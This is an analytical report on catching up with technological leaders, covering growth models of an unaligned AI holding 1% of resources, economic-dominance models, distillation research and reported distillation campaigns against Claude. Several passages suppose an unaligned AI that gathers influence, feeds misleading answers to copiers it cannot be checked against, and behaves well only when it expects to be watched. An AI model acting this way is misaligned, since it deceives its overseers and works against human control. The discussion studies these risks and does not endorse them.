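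If the leader grows at a steady rate, a follower that copies it with a fixed delay stays at a constant fraction of the leader's level. To raise that fraction, the follower has to shorten the delay. If the leader's growth accelerates, the fraction falls even though the delay is the same. For example, suppose the leader's first doubling takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower 12 months behind is at half the leader's level after the first doubling. Nine months later the leader's level is nearly five times the follower's, and six weeks after that it is nearly nine times.

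### How long a 99% majority lasts

In Christiano's starting position, humans hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the danger with two investors, one who doubles their money every year and one who triples it. If human resources double yearly and the AI's triple, the AI gains on the humans by a factor of 1.5 each year. After *t* years

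human share = 99 / (99 + 1.5^*t*)

The two sides are equal when 1.5^*t* reaches 99, after about 11 years and four months. If humans eventually learn to grow as fast as the AI, both sides triple every year from then on, and their shares stop changing. The human share in the table for each date is therefore also the share humans would keep permanently if they matched the AI's growth on that date.

| Years before humans match the AI's growth | Share they keep |
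|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 3% |

Humans can be a few years late at these speeds without being overtaken because they start so far ahead. But the delays add up. If the AI finds a new way to grow 1.5 times as fast as humans every time they catch up, and humans need two years to copy each one, five such improvements set them back as much as a single ten-year delay.

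Humans have less time to match the AI's growth as that growth speeds up. If the AI doubled every month while humans doubled every year, the two sides would be equal after about seven months. Humans who matched its growth after six months would keep 69%, and those who took a year would keep less than 5%.

Humans could keep most of the world's resources even if only some of them copied the AI. If people with a tenth of human resources tripled them from the first day while everyone else went on doubling, the fast-growing humans would start with 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI with 1%. They would grow as fast as the AI and always have 9.9 times as much, so humans would keep at least 91% in the long run. However, nearly all of that share would belong to the people who copied first, leaving other humans with almost nothing.

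The AI's constant growth rate is the least realistic part of the example. By the time the two sides are equal, the AI has multiplied its resources by a factor of more than 250,000. A small investor can often grow quickly because there are plenty of opportunities for its size, and its growth slows once it has used them up. If the AI's growth slowed too, humans would have longer to copy it.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

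Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that the country leading in AI might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country with AGI could quickly turn extra output into extra workers, which countries can't do today, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Davidson therefore expected growth rates to rise, though he noted that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

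If larger economies then grow faster, a small lead can become overwhelming. The table shows a simple model with no trade or copying, in which each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. The larger economy starts with 60% of total output and at first grows at 3% a year, while the smaller one grows at 2%.

| Year | Growth of the larger economy | Growth of the smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
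|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

Davidson then considered the effect of trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output, such as the United States, would lose to a bloc of all the others unless its share rose above half. Davidson thought AI might raise the American share that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimated that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. That is roughly right if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, which would take the American share from 25% to 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

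No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers around the world. Davidson replied that a leader could accept a temporary loss from ending trade. If everyone's output fell to a third, the leader would still have the larger share, and an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon recover. The leader could also use the threat of ending trade to negotiate a deal that preserved its advantage.

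Davidson found copying the most convincing objection. Others can adopt the leader's discoveries without having to make them themselves. He pointed out that DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques, and that a rival can take apart any chip or robot it buys. He concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

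Davidson also gave a reason to expect technology to spread by default. A country with AGI would have abundant mental labour but only some of the world's factories, materials and manual workers, so its companies could earn the most by selling AI services abroad. For example, an American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. A government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to foreign competitors. Davidson was unsure how far technology would spread this way, because an AI company without competitors might keep most of the profits and gradually buy the factories.

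A bloc might not hold together long enough to outgrow everyone else. If 51 people out of 100 form one and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might stop people from joining. Davidson thought a shared ideology could overcome the fear, and a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

Two differences between an unaligned AI and Davidson's leading country would affect whether humans could keep up. The AI would have only 1% of the world's resources, so the advantage of size would favour humans unless the AI's technology was much better. But Davidson expects copying partly because companies compete for sales and the public may object to dominating other countries, and neither pressure would restrain an AI.

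### When a lead feeds on itself

Davidson's conclusion depends on whether copying closes the gap faster than growth opens it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models the conditions for each outcome. In the model, a leading economy and a follower both use AGI. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely they deploy it (*z*), the hardware they have to run it (*h*) and income (*y*), measuring each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies.

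The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, with simplified notation,

yearly change in *x* = *a* · *x* + β · *z*

yearly change in *z* = ρ · *x* + *b* · *z*

yearly change in *h* = μ · *y* + *c* · *h*

The terms *a*, *b* and *c* describe how each gap changes on its own. If *a* is −0.14, copying and the spread of knowledge halve the technology gap about every five years. If *a* is positive, the gap widens by itself because better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. β is how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, ρ is how much better AI increases its use, and μ is how much of an income advantage goes into more hardware.

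When hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the gaps close only if

*a* + *b* < 0 and *a* · *b* > β · ρ

In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so either gap would halve in three and a half years on its own. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is far more than the 0.04 from multiplying *a* and *b*, so the leader pulls away. Copying is fast, but the leader gains faster because wider use improves the AI and better AI spreads its use. The gaps would close if β and ρ were both below 0.2.

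When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy its AI as widely as it wants. With fast investment, the main condition for the gaps to close becomes

*a* · (*c* + μ) > β · μ

Another of Sytsma's examples sets *a*, *b* and *c* at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. The left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.010, so the gaps close, but halving them takes more than 30 years. If hardware were plentiful, the gaps would widen with the same values. If μ doubles to 0.1, the left side falls to 0.0075 and the right side rises to 0.020. The gaps then widen despite the hardware shortage, because the leader spends so much of its extra income on hardware.

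### What the simulations can and can't tell

No one knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs and widened in the rest. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In most of the other runs with widening gaps, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

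These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive, meaning AI improvement was self-reinforcing, in about five out of eight runs. A positive *a* always makes the gaps widen in this model, and 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap had one.

The runs with a negative *a*, of which there should have been about 1,500, are more informative about whether copying can work without self-reinforcing AI progress. The gap closed in roughly 56% of them and reached a hundredfold in only about 5%, nearly always through reinvesting income in hardware. The disagreement about whether followers can catch up is therefore mainly about whether *a* is positive.

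Sytsma's upper limit of 0.50 rests on guesses. He assumed that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's gain would remain after others copied it. The result is the speed at which a leader would pull ahead, but the model uses it as the rate at which the gap compounds, which is a different quantity.

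Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower tries to slow the leader down once the leader is five times as rich. For runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the table shows how often the follower prevented this within 20 years.

| Follower's response | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and expansion | 3% | 30% |
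| Medium restrictions of this kind | 6% | 68% |
| Strong restrictions of this kind | 12% | 93% |
| Strong limits on the leader's access to foreign markets | 1% | 19% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference between the columns is large. With self-reinforcing progress, strong restrictions that failed to prevent the hundredfold gap delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. They prevented the gap about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, and less often the longer it waited. In the model, a coalition that tries copying first may therefore be too late to restrict the leader.

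The model leaves out much that could help a follower. In the model, copying doesn't speed up as the gap widens, although a follower further behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma notes that allowing for this could keep the gap limited, though very large, instead of letting it grow forever. The model's economies also can't form alliances, and each produces a single good. It also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, which removes the shortage of human labour that might otherwise slow the leader. In an appendix, Sytsma finds that gaps can still widen if AGI and humans are imperfect substitutes, though the feedback from deployment is weaker while human work remains important.

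For Christiano's question, Sytsma's most serious omission is loss of control. Sytsma assumes that AGI does what its operators want, so the leader is a country and not an AI. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources would lead in technology but have far less hardware and income than humans. Reinvestment would initially help the humans because they would have far more to invest, while a positive value of *a* would help the AI.

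### How fast the leaders are moving now

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some idea of the leaders' speed. It reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, the model that first powered ChatGPT. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

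In METR's analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year. A follower one year behind OpenAI would previously have trailed it by about 0.022 in loss. At the new rate it would trail by about 0.156, which is about seven years of progress at the earlier rate.

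The faster trend covers less than a year at one company, and OpenAI measured the losses on its own code. The speedup may also reflect a one-time gain. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of delayed research at once. If so, followers could eventually make the same jump, and the leader's extra advantage would disappear.

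Broader measures of ability didn't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns useful skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

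Progress on those broader measures had already sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model capabilities began rising 90% faster that April, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. But in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures showed no acceleration. That measure gave models only five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a skill that recent training had not focused on.

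Progress at Anthropic sped up later, in 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with research, which would be a sign that *a* is becoming positive. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got the year before. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, at different times, while progress in the best available models did not speed up twice. On this account, Anthropic was a follower that adopted the method late, gained as much from it as the leader had, and then moved ahead.

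In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as moderate evidence that AI progress will become self-reinforcing. He asks how much research AI can do as it improves, how much that research adds when computing hardware is limited, and how much better the resulting AI is. He raised his estimate most for the amount of research AI can do. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled even though its training hardware grew no faster than before, so limited hardware hadn't yet prevented AI from speeding up progress. But hardware could still limit the speed-up later, and Davidson considers an accelerating loop "far from inevitable".

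### Bottlenecks and ceilings

Physical work could keep a leader from speeding up indefinitely. Suppose thinking and programming take up 90% of a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the rest. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only about nine times as fast. Even if AI did them instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast. Construction is slow too. Sytsma cites estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years.

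Some better algorithms, such as the transformer, are only worth using with more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this makes rapid progress on fixed hardware less likely. He expects the effect to be small because he thinks AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and hardware doesn't grow enough in that time to exaggerate the progress much.

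A bottleneck helps a follower only if it slows the leader more than the follower. If both need five years to build a factory, the leader can start first and stay ahead. But when building is the slow step, humans benefit from owning most of the factories. A slower leader also gains less ground during a given delay.

Leaders might also slow down deliberately. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A company that kept to a limit would give followers time to catch up, including those that hadn't agreed to it. An unaligned AI seeking influence would have no reason to accept such limits.

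If technology has a ceiling, every follower that keeps copying eventually reaches it. A solar panel can't turn more than 100% of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity, and other machines have their own limits. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, which doubles ever faster, stops at 16 times its starting level. A follower 12 months behind is then at less than an eighth of the leader's level, but it catches up 12 months later.

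Catching up in technology doesn't restore a lost share of resources, however. Humans who match the AI's growth after ten years in the 99-to-1 example keep 63%, and that share doesn't change if technology then stops improving for everyone. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson argued in 2025 that a leader that used a temporary advantage to claim most of the rest could remain ahead after every rival had the same technology. He left open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space. If it could, a follower that reached the technological ceiling a year late might have equally good machines but very few resources to run them.

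## Copying AI models: distillation and the lag behind the frontier

Some AI developers already use distillation to copy systems that outperform their own. Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. American companies and government agencies say that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a huge scale. If so, these developers are in a similar position to humans who use a weaker AI to copy a more capable one.

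### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. The simplest kind of distillation has four steps:

1. The copier collects questions, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies.
3. It throws out bad replies, for instance those with the wrong answer to a maths problem.
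4. It trains the student to predict each saved reply, token by token.

In the last step, the copier adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's token)

averaged over all the tokens. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, the loss for that token is 2.3. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the loss is 0.22. After many thousands of replies the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, ideally even on new questions.

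How much the student can learn depends on how much of the teacher the copier can see.

| What the copier has | What it can pass on to the student |
|---|---|
| Final answers | The teacher's conclusions and its way of writing |
| Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers | The steps that led to each answer |
| Token probabilities | How likely the teacher considered the words it didn't write |
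| The parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run | The whole model, with no need for a student |

A teacher model's probabilities contain more information than its saved answers. A teacher asked for the capital of Australia might give Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 8%. The saved answer contains only the word "Canberra", while the probabilities also show that Sydney is the most likely mistake. Probabilities also make it possible to train a student on its own attempts, which is called on-policy distillation. The student writes a reply, the teacher gives its own probability for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model because they can't see its probabilities.

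### Style before ability

Early copies of ChatGPT looked better than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

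On a test of factual questions, for example, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had learned to sound like ChatGPT. Where ChatGPT wrote a list, the model did so 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. The raters had mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

Copying worked better on a narrow task. When the researchers trained the same model on several thousand ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that a modest amount of later training mainly teaches it to use the abilities it already has.

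Reasoning traces changed what distillation could achieve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes distilling R1, a model that reasons at length, into a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students. It did much better than a same-sized model that DeepSeek had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher.

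*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation. In its experiments, the base model limited what reinforcement learning could achieve, while distillation from R1 gave a 7-billion-parameter model ways of reasoning that it had lacked. A follower may therefore learn from a leader's traces what it wouldn't have found through its own practice.

### Students that are too far behind

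A reasoning trace helps a student model only if the student can follow it. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. The solutions came from two teachers with 32 billion parameters each, one that reasoned at length and one that reasoned briefly. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five maths tests.

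| Student's parameters | Trained on long reasoning | Trained on short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The largest student gained almost 14 points from the more elaborate reasoning, while the three smallest did worse with it. Small students that already specialised in maths had less trouble, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict. An easier curriculum also helped. The 3-billion-parameter student got its highest score, 45.9, when it was trained on one long solution for every four short ones.

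These comparisons, however, left out the students' scores from before distillation. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated them with those scores included in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the comparisons mainly showed which solutions harmed the student least.

They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one. Distillation consistently helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those, they saw signs that the smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher. But on tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mostly because a better teacher solves more problems and so supplies more worked examples.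 The test sets were small and most results came from a single run, so the pattern on any one task could be due to chance.

A teacher model's size can make it hard to learn from, and so can the family of models it comes from. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. Teachers from an unfamiliar family often did badly too, perhaps because their reasoning was too unlike the student's.

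The most systematic measurements come from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results. In simplified notation,

student's loss = teacher's loss + *m* × (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

*N* is the student's number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and *A*, *B*, α, β and γ are constants. The second term, which measures what the student fails to copy, shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. But *m* rises as the teacher improves relative to what the student could learn by itself, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

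A better teacher model can produce a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Suppose a teacher has a loss of 2.2 and a student gets within 0.2 of it, ending at 2.4. If a better teacher has a loss of 2.0 but the same student gets only within 0.5 of it, the student ends at 2.5.

Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation is worth the computing power. If a developer has to train a teacher to make a single student, it would do better to train the student in the ordinary way. If the teacher already exists, distillation is the better choice until the student has enough data and computing power for ordinary training to do as well. A follower benefits because the leader has already paid for the teacher. This saves the follower money and time but does not improve the best model it can eventually build.

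These student models learned from the teacher's probabilities during pretraining, and even the largest was tiny by current standards. The formula is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a company could copy a rival's model by training on answers bought from it.

### Students that match their teachers

Some students do catch up, at least on the tests they trained for. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports a 72-billion-parameter student that scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8% for the 671-billion-parameter R1. The student trailed R1 by about two points in programming and nearly six on a test of graduate-level science.

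Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, went further with MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. They used specialist teachers for different subjects, then combined the teachers' skills in one student through on-policy distillation.

| Test | Student before | Specialist teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Maths (HMMT 2025) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
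| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |

The student equalled or beat its teachers on most tests, but conditions were ideal. Each teacher starts as a copy of the student, and developers then train it in one subject by reinforcement learning. The gaps between teacher and student were small, the developers could see every output probability, and the models already wrote in much the same way. Ma and colleagues found that this common origin was critical for stable training. Their method is a good way for a company to combine skills its models already have. A follower copying a rival's closed model has none of these advantages.

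Copying one skill can also damage others. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned agent tasks from 8-billion-parameter teachers. Training on the teachers' saved replies gave the student 99.3% of the available improvement but lowered its scores in other areas by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation gave it 73.3% of the improvement but lowered the other scores by only 3.3 points. When the teachers were no larger than the student, training on saved replies lowered those scores by only 5.4 points.

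### Copying in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of extracting the abilities of its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven developers.

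| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
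| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. However, they cover different periods, and Anthropic may also have become better at spotting the campaigns.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. By comparison, the manufacturers in Mansfield's study needed about a year to learn in detail how a rival's product worked.

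Some of these exchanges helped with model development in ways other than supplying answers for a student model to imitate. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude score training data and write practice tasks, SenseTime had it write the software for its distillation, and Alibaba used it for research on the design of new models. Companies copying a laser or an aircraft had no such help from the machine itself.

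The US government made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six firms. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy for developing AI, and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in 2026, to train Kimi K3, released in July of the same year. If that is right, material from one of the leader's newest models reached a competitor's product within months.

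### How much of the progress distillation explains

The accusers have an interest in the dispute. Anthropic competes with these firms and supports export controls on chips. In its February post, it argued that Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. OpenAI has made similar complaints. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, quotes OpenAI's statement to a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain the outputs of American models for distillation. This gives Anthropic's account some corroboration, though OpenAI is also a competitor.

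Anthropic has also faced criticism for copying. Fortune (2026) noted in its coverage of the February accusations that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of training on books downloaded from pirate libraries.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The list may include models distilled for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong.

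Nobody has measured how much the distilled data helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector. The number of exchanges indicates how much effort a developer put into collecting data, but the developer could discard most of that data.

There is also evidence that DeepSeek's method works without a reasoning model to copy. DeepSeek's researchers tested their reinforcement learning on a small maths model released in August 2024, the month before OpenAI launched o1, the first reasoning model. The maths model can't have been trained on any reasoning model's traces, yet it developed advanced ways of reasoning through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek may still have copied a reasoning model when it trained R1.

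Chinese developers also distil their own models, as Xiaomi did. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 was distilled from more than ten teacher models. The training used the teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A company can get these from its own models, but not normally from a rival's closed model.

The amount of data also suggests that distillation played a limited role. According to the advisory, billions of tokens were extracted, while pretraining a strong model takes many trillions. Even if each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, the total would be about 300 billion. That much distilled data can't replace pretraining, but it could still be decisive in the later stages, where developers teach a model to reason and to work as an agent. Most likely, these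 firms built competent base models largely by themselves, then used American models to finish them faster and more cheaply. If so, it is an exaggeration to call distillation "the core", but it would also be wrong to leave it out.

### About seven months behind

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months in recent years, according to Just Security. This is a short delay compared with those of the manufacturers and countries described earlier. But the time horizons METR measures now double twice as fast as they used to, so a follower seven months behind can do tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's, instead of half as long.

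The figure probably understates the gap, partly because the best-known benchmarks test programming, reasoning and work as an agent, the same skills that the campaigns against Claude concentrated on. If distillation improves those skills while others stay the same or decline, as happened to the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the copy will look closer to the leader than it is. On the other hand, Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Better general reasoning may carry over to subjects the copier never asked about, unlike the facts and phrases copied in 2023.

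Comparisons of released models also leave out models that leaders haven't released. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public, and it says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. If a leader used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that matched the model seven months after its release would be ten months behind the leader.

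Distillation alone can't close a copier's gap with the frontier, because the copier can't start until it has access to the teacher model, needs time to collect data and train, and is roughly limited by the teacher's ability. DeepSeek's researchers say of their own work that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

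### A leader that doesn't want to be copied

The Chinese developers could copy American models because American developers sold access to them, because the Chinese developers had good engineers, chips and base models, and because the American models did what they asked. An unaligned AI competing for influence would change each of these conditions.

A technological leader might sell finished results, such as a drug or a piece of software, but keep the reasoning behind them private. Anthropic has moved in this direction by having Claude summarise its internal reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training.

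Human leaders also weaken each other's defences, because a follower can copy whichever leading model is least protected. When Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards made the results so poor that Zhipu gave up. It turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. If a single AI were far ahead of all others, it would have no competitor from which humans could learn the same skills.

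Humans would keep their engineers and most of their chips, at least at first. Whether these would be enough to copy a more capable AI depends on the size of the gap. Chinese developers are months behind and have base models that can follow most of what Claude writes. If the best aligned AI were as far behind the unaligned one as a 3-billion-parameter model is behind R1, training it on the unaligned AI's longer, cleverer demonstrations might not help and could make it worse.

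The models' cooperation is the condition least likely to last. Claude graded answers and wrote training software for its maker's competitors because it normally does what users ask. An AI that recognised an attempt to copy it could refuse, or give answers that spoil the copy. The American agencies recommend that companies spoil copies by subtly altering their replies to suspected distillers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) suggests how this might work for reasoning traces. Certain sentences in a trace strongly influence the rest, and after distillation the student's attention to sentences resembled the teacher's more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.70 to 0.78 on one measure. Tampering with the influential sentences may therefore disrupt what a student learns.

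A copier can guard against misleading answers by checking them where possible, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. But an AI that wanted to mislead its copiers could limit its deception to answers they couldn't check.

Humans who controlled the computers running the AI could copy its parameters even without its cooperation, but the copy would have the same goals as the original.

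### Whether goals come with the ability

Distillation might avoid that problem if a student model could learn an unaligned AI's skills without its goals. The evidence on what else student models learn is mixed.

Some traits do pass from teacher to student. The students in the 2023 experiments became less toxic as they trained on ChatGPT's replies, because they learned to decline the same kinds of request. Anthropic, however, says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to models distilled from it. These findings can both be true, because some of Anthropic's safeguards are separate programs that block requests before or after Claude sees them, so they never appear in its answers. A copier can also leave refusals out of the training data.

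Leaving out the bad examples may not be enough, though. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of the same base model, the student, on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the training data never mentioned owls. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that had been trained to behave badly sometimes gave violent or harmful answers to ordinary questions. When teacher and student came from different base models, the effect mostly disappeared.

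Ma and colleagues found that distillation is most stable when teacher and student have a common origin. Hidden traits also pass most easily between such models. A student built on an unrelated base model should be less likely to pick up those traits, but it will often find the teacher harder to learn from.

A fondness for owls is also very different from a plan to gain power. Researchers could detect the owl preference by asking about it, while an unaligned AI might behave well whenever it expected people to be watching. A student trained on a record of that good behaviour might learn only to behave well, or it might also learn to stop when it expected no one to be watching. Testing would not show which it had learned, because both kinds of student would pass the same tests.

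## What people learn from AI that outperforms them

Professional Go players have spent a decade studying programs that beat them, and researchers can use records of their games to measure how much they learned. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

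### Better players, same gap

They judged the first 60 moves of each game with KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move the player chose, and after the move KataGo would have chosen. In percentages,

decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player scores 97.

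The quality of Go players' decisions changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other strong programs appeared. Most moves improved by about 0.6 points, while the first move in a game to depart from every recorded sequence improved by about 1.1 points. These new moves went from 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016 to 0.1 points worse afterwards. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game.

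Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move would add about 18 percentage points to the chance of beating an opponent who hadn't improved.

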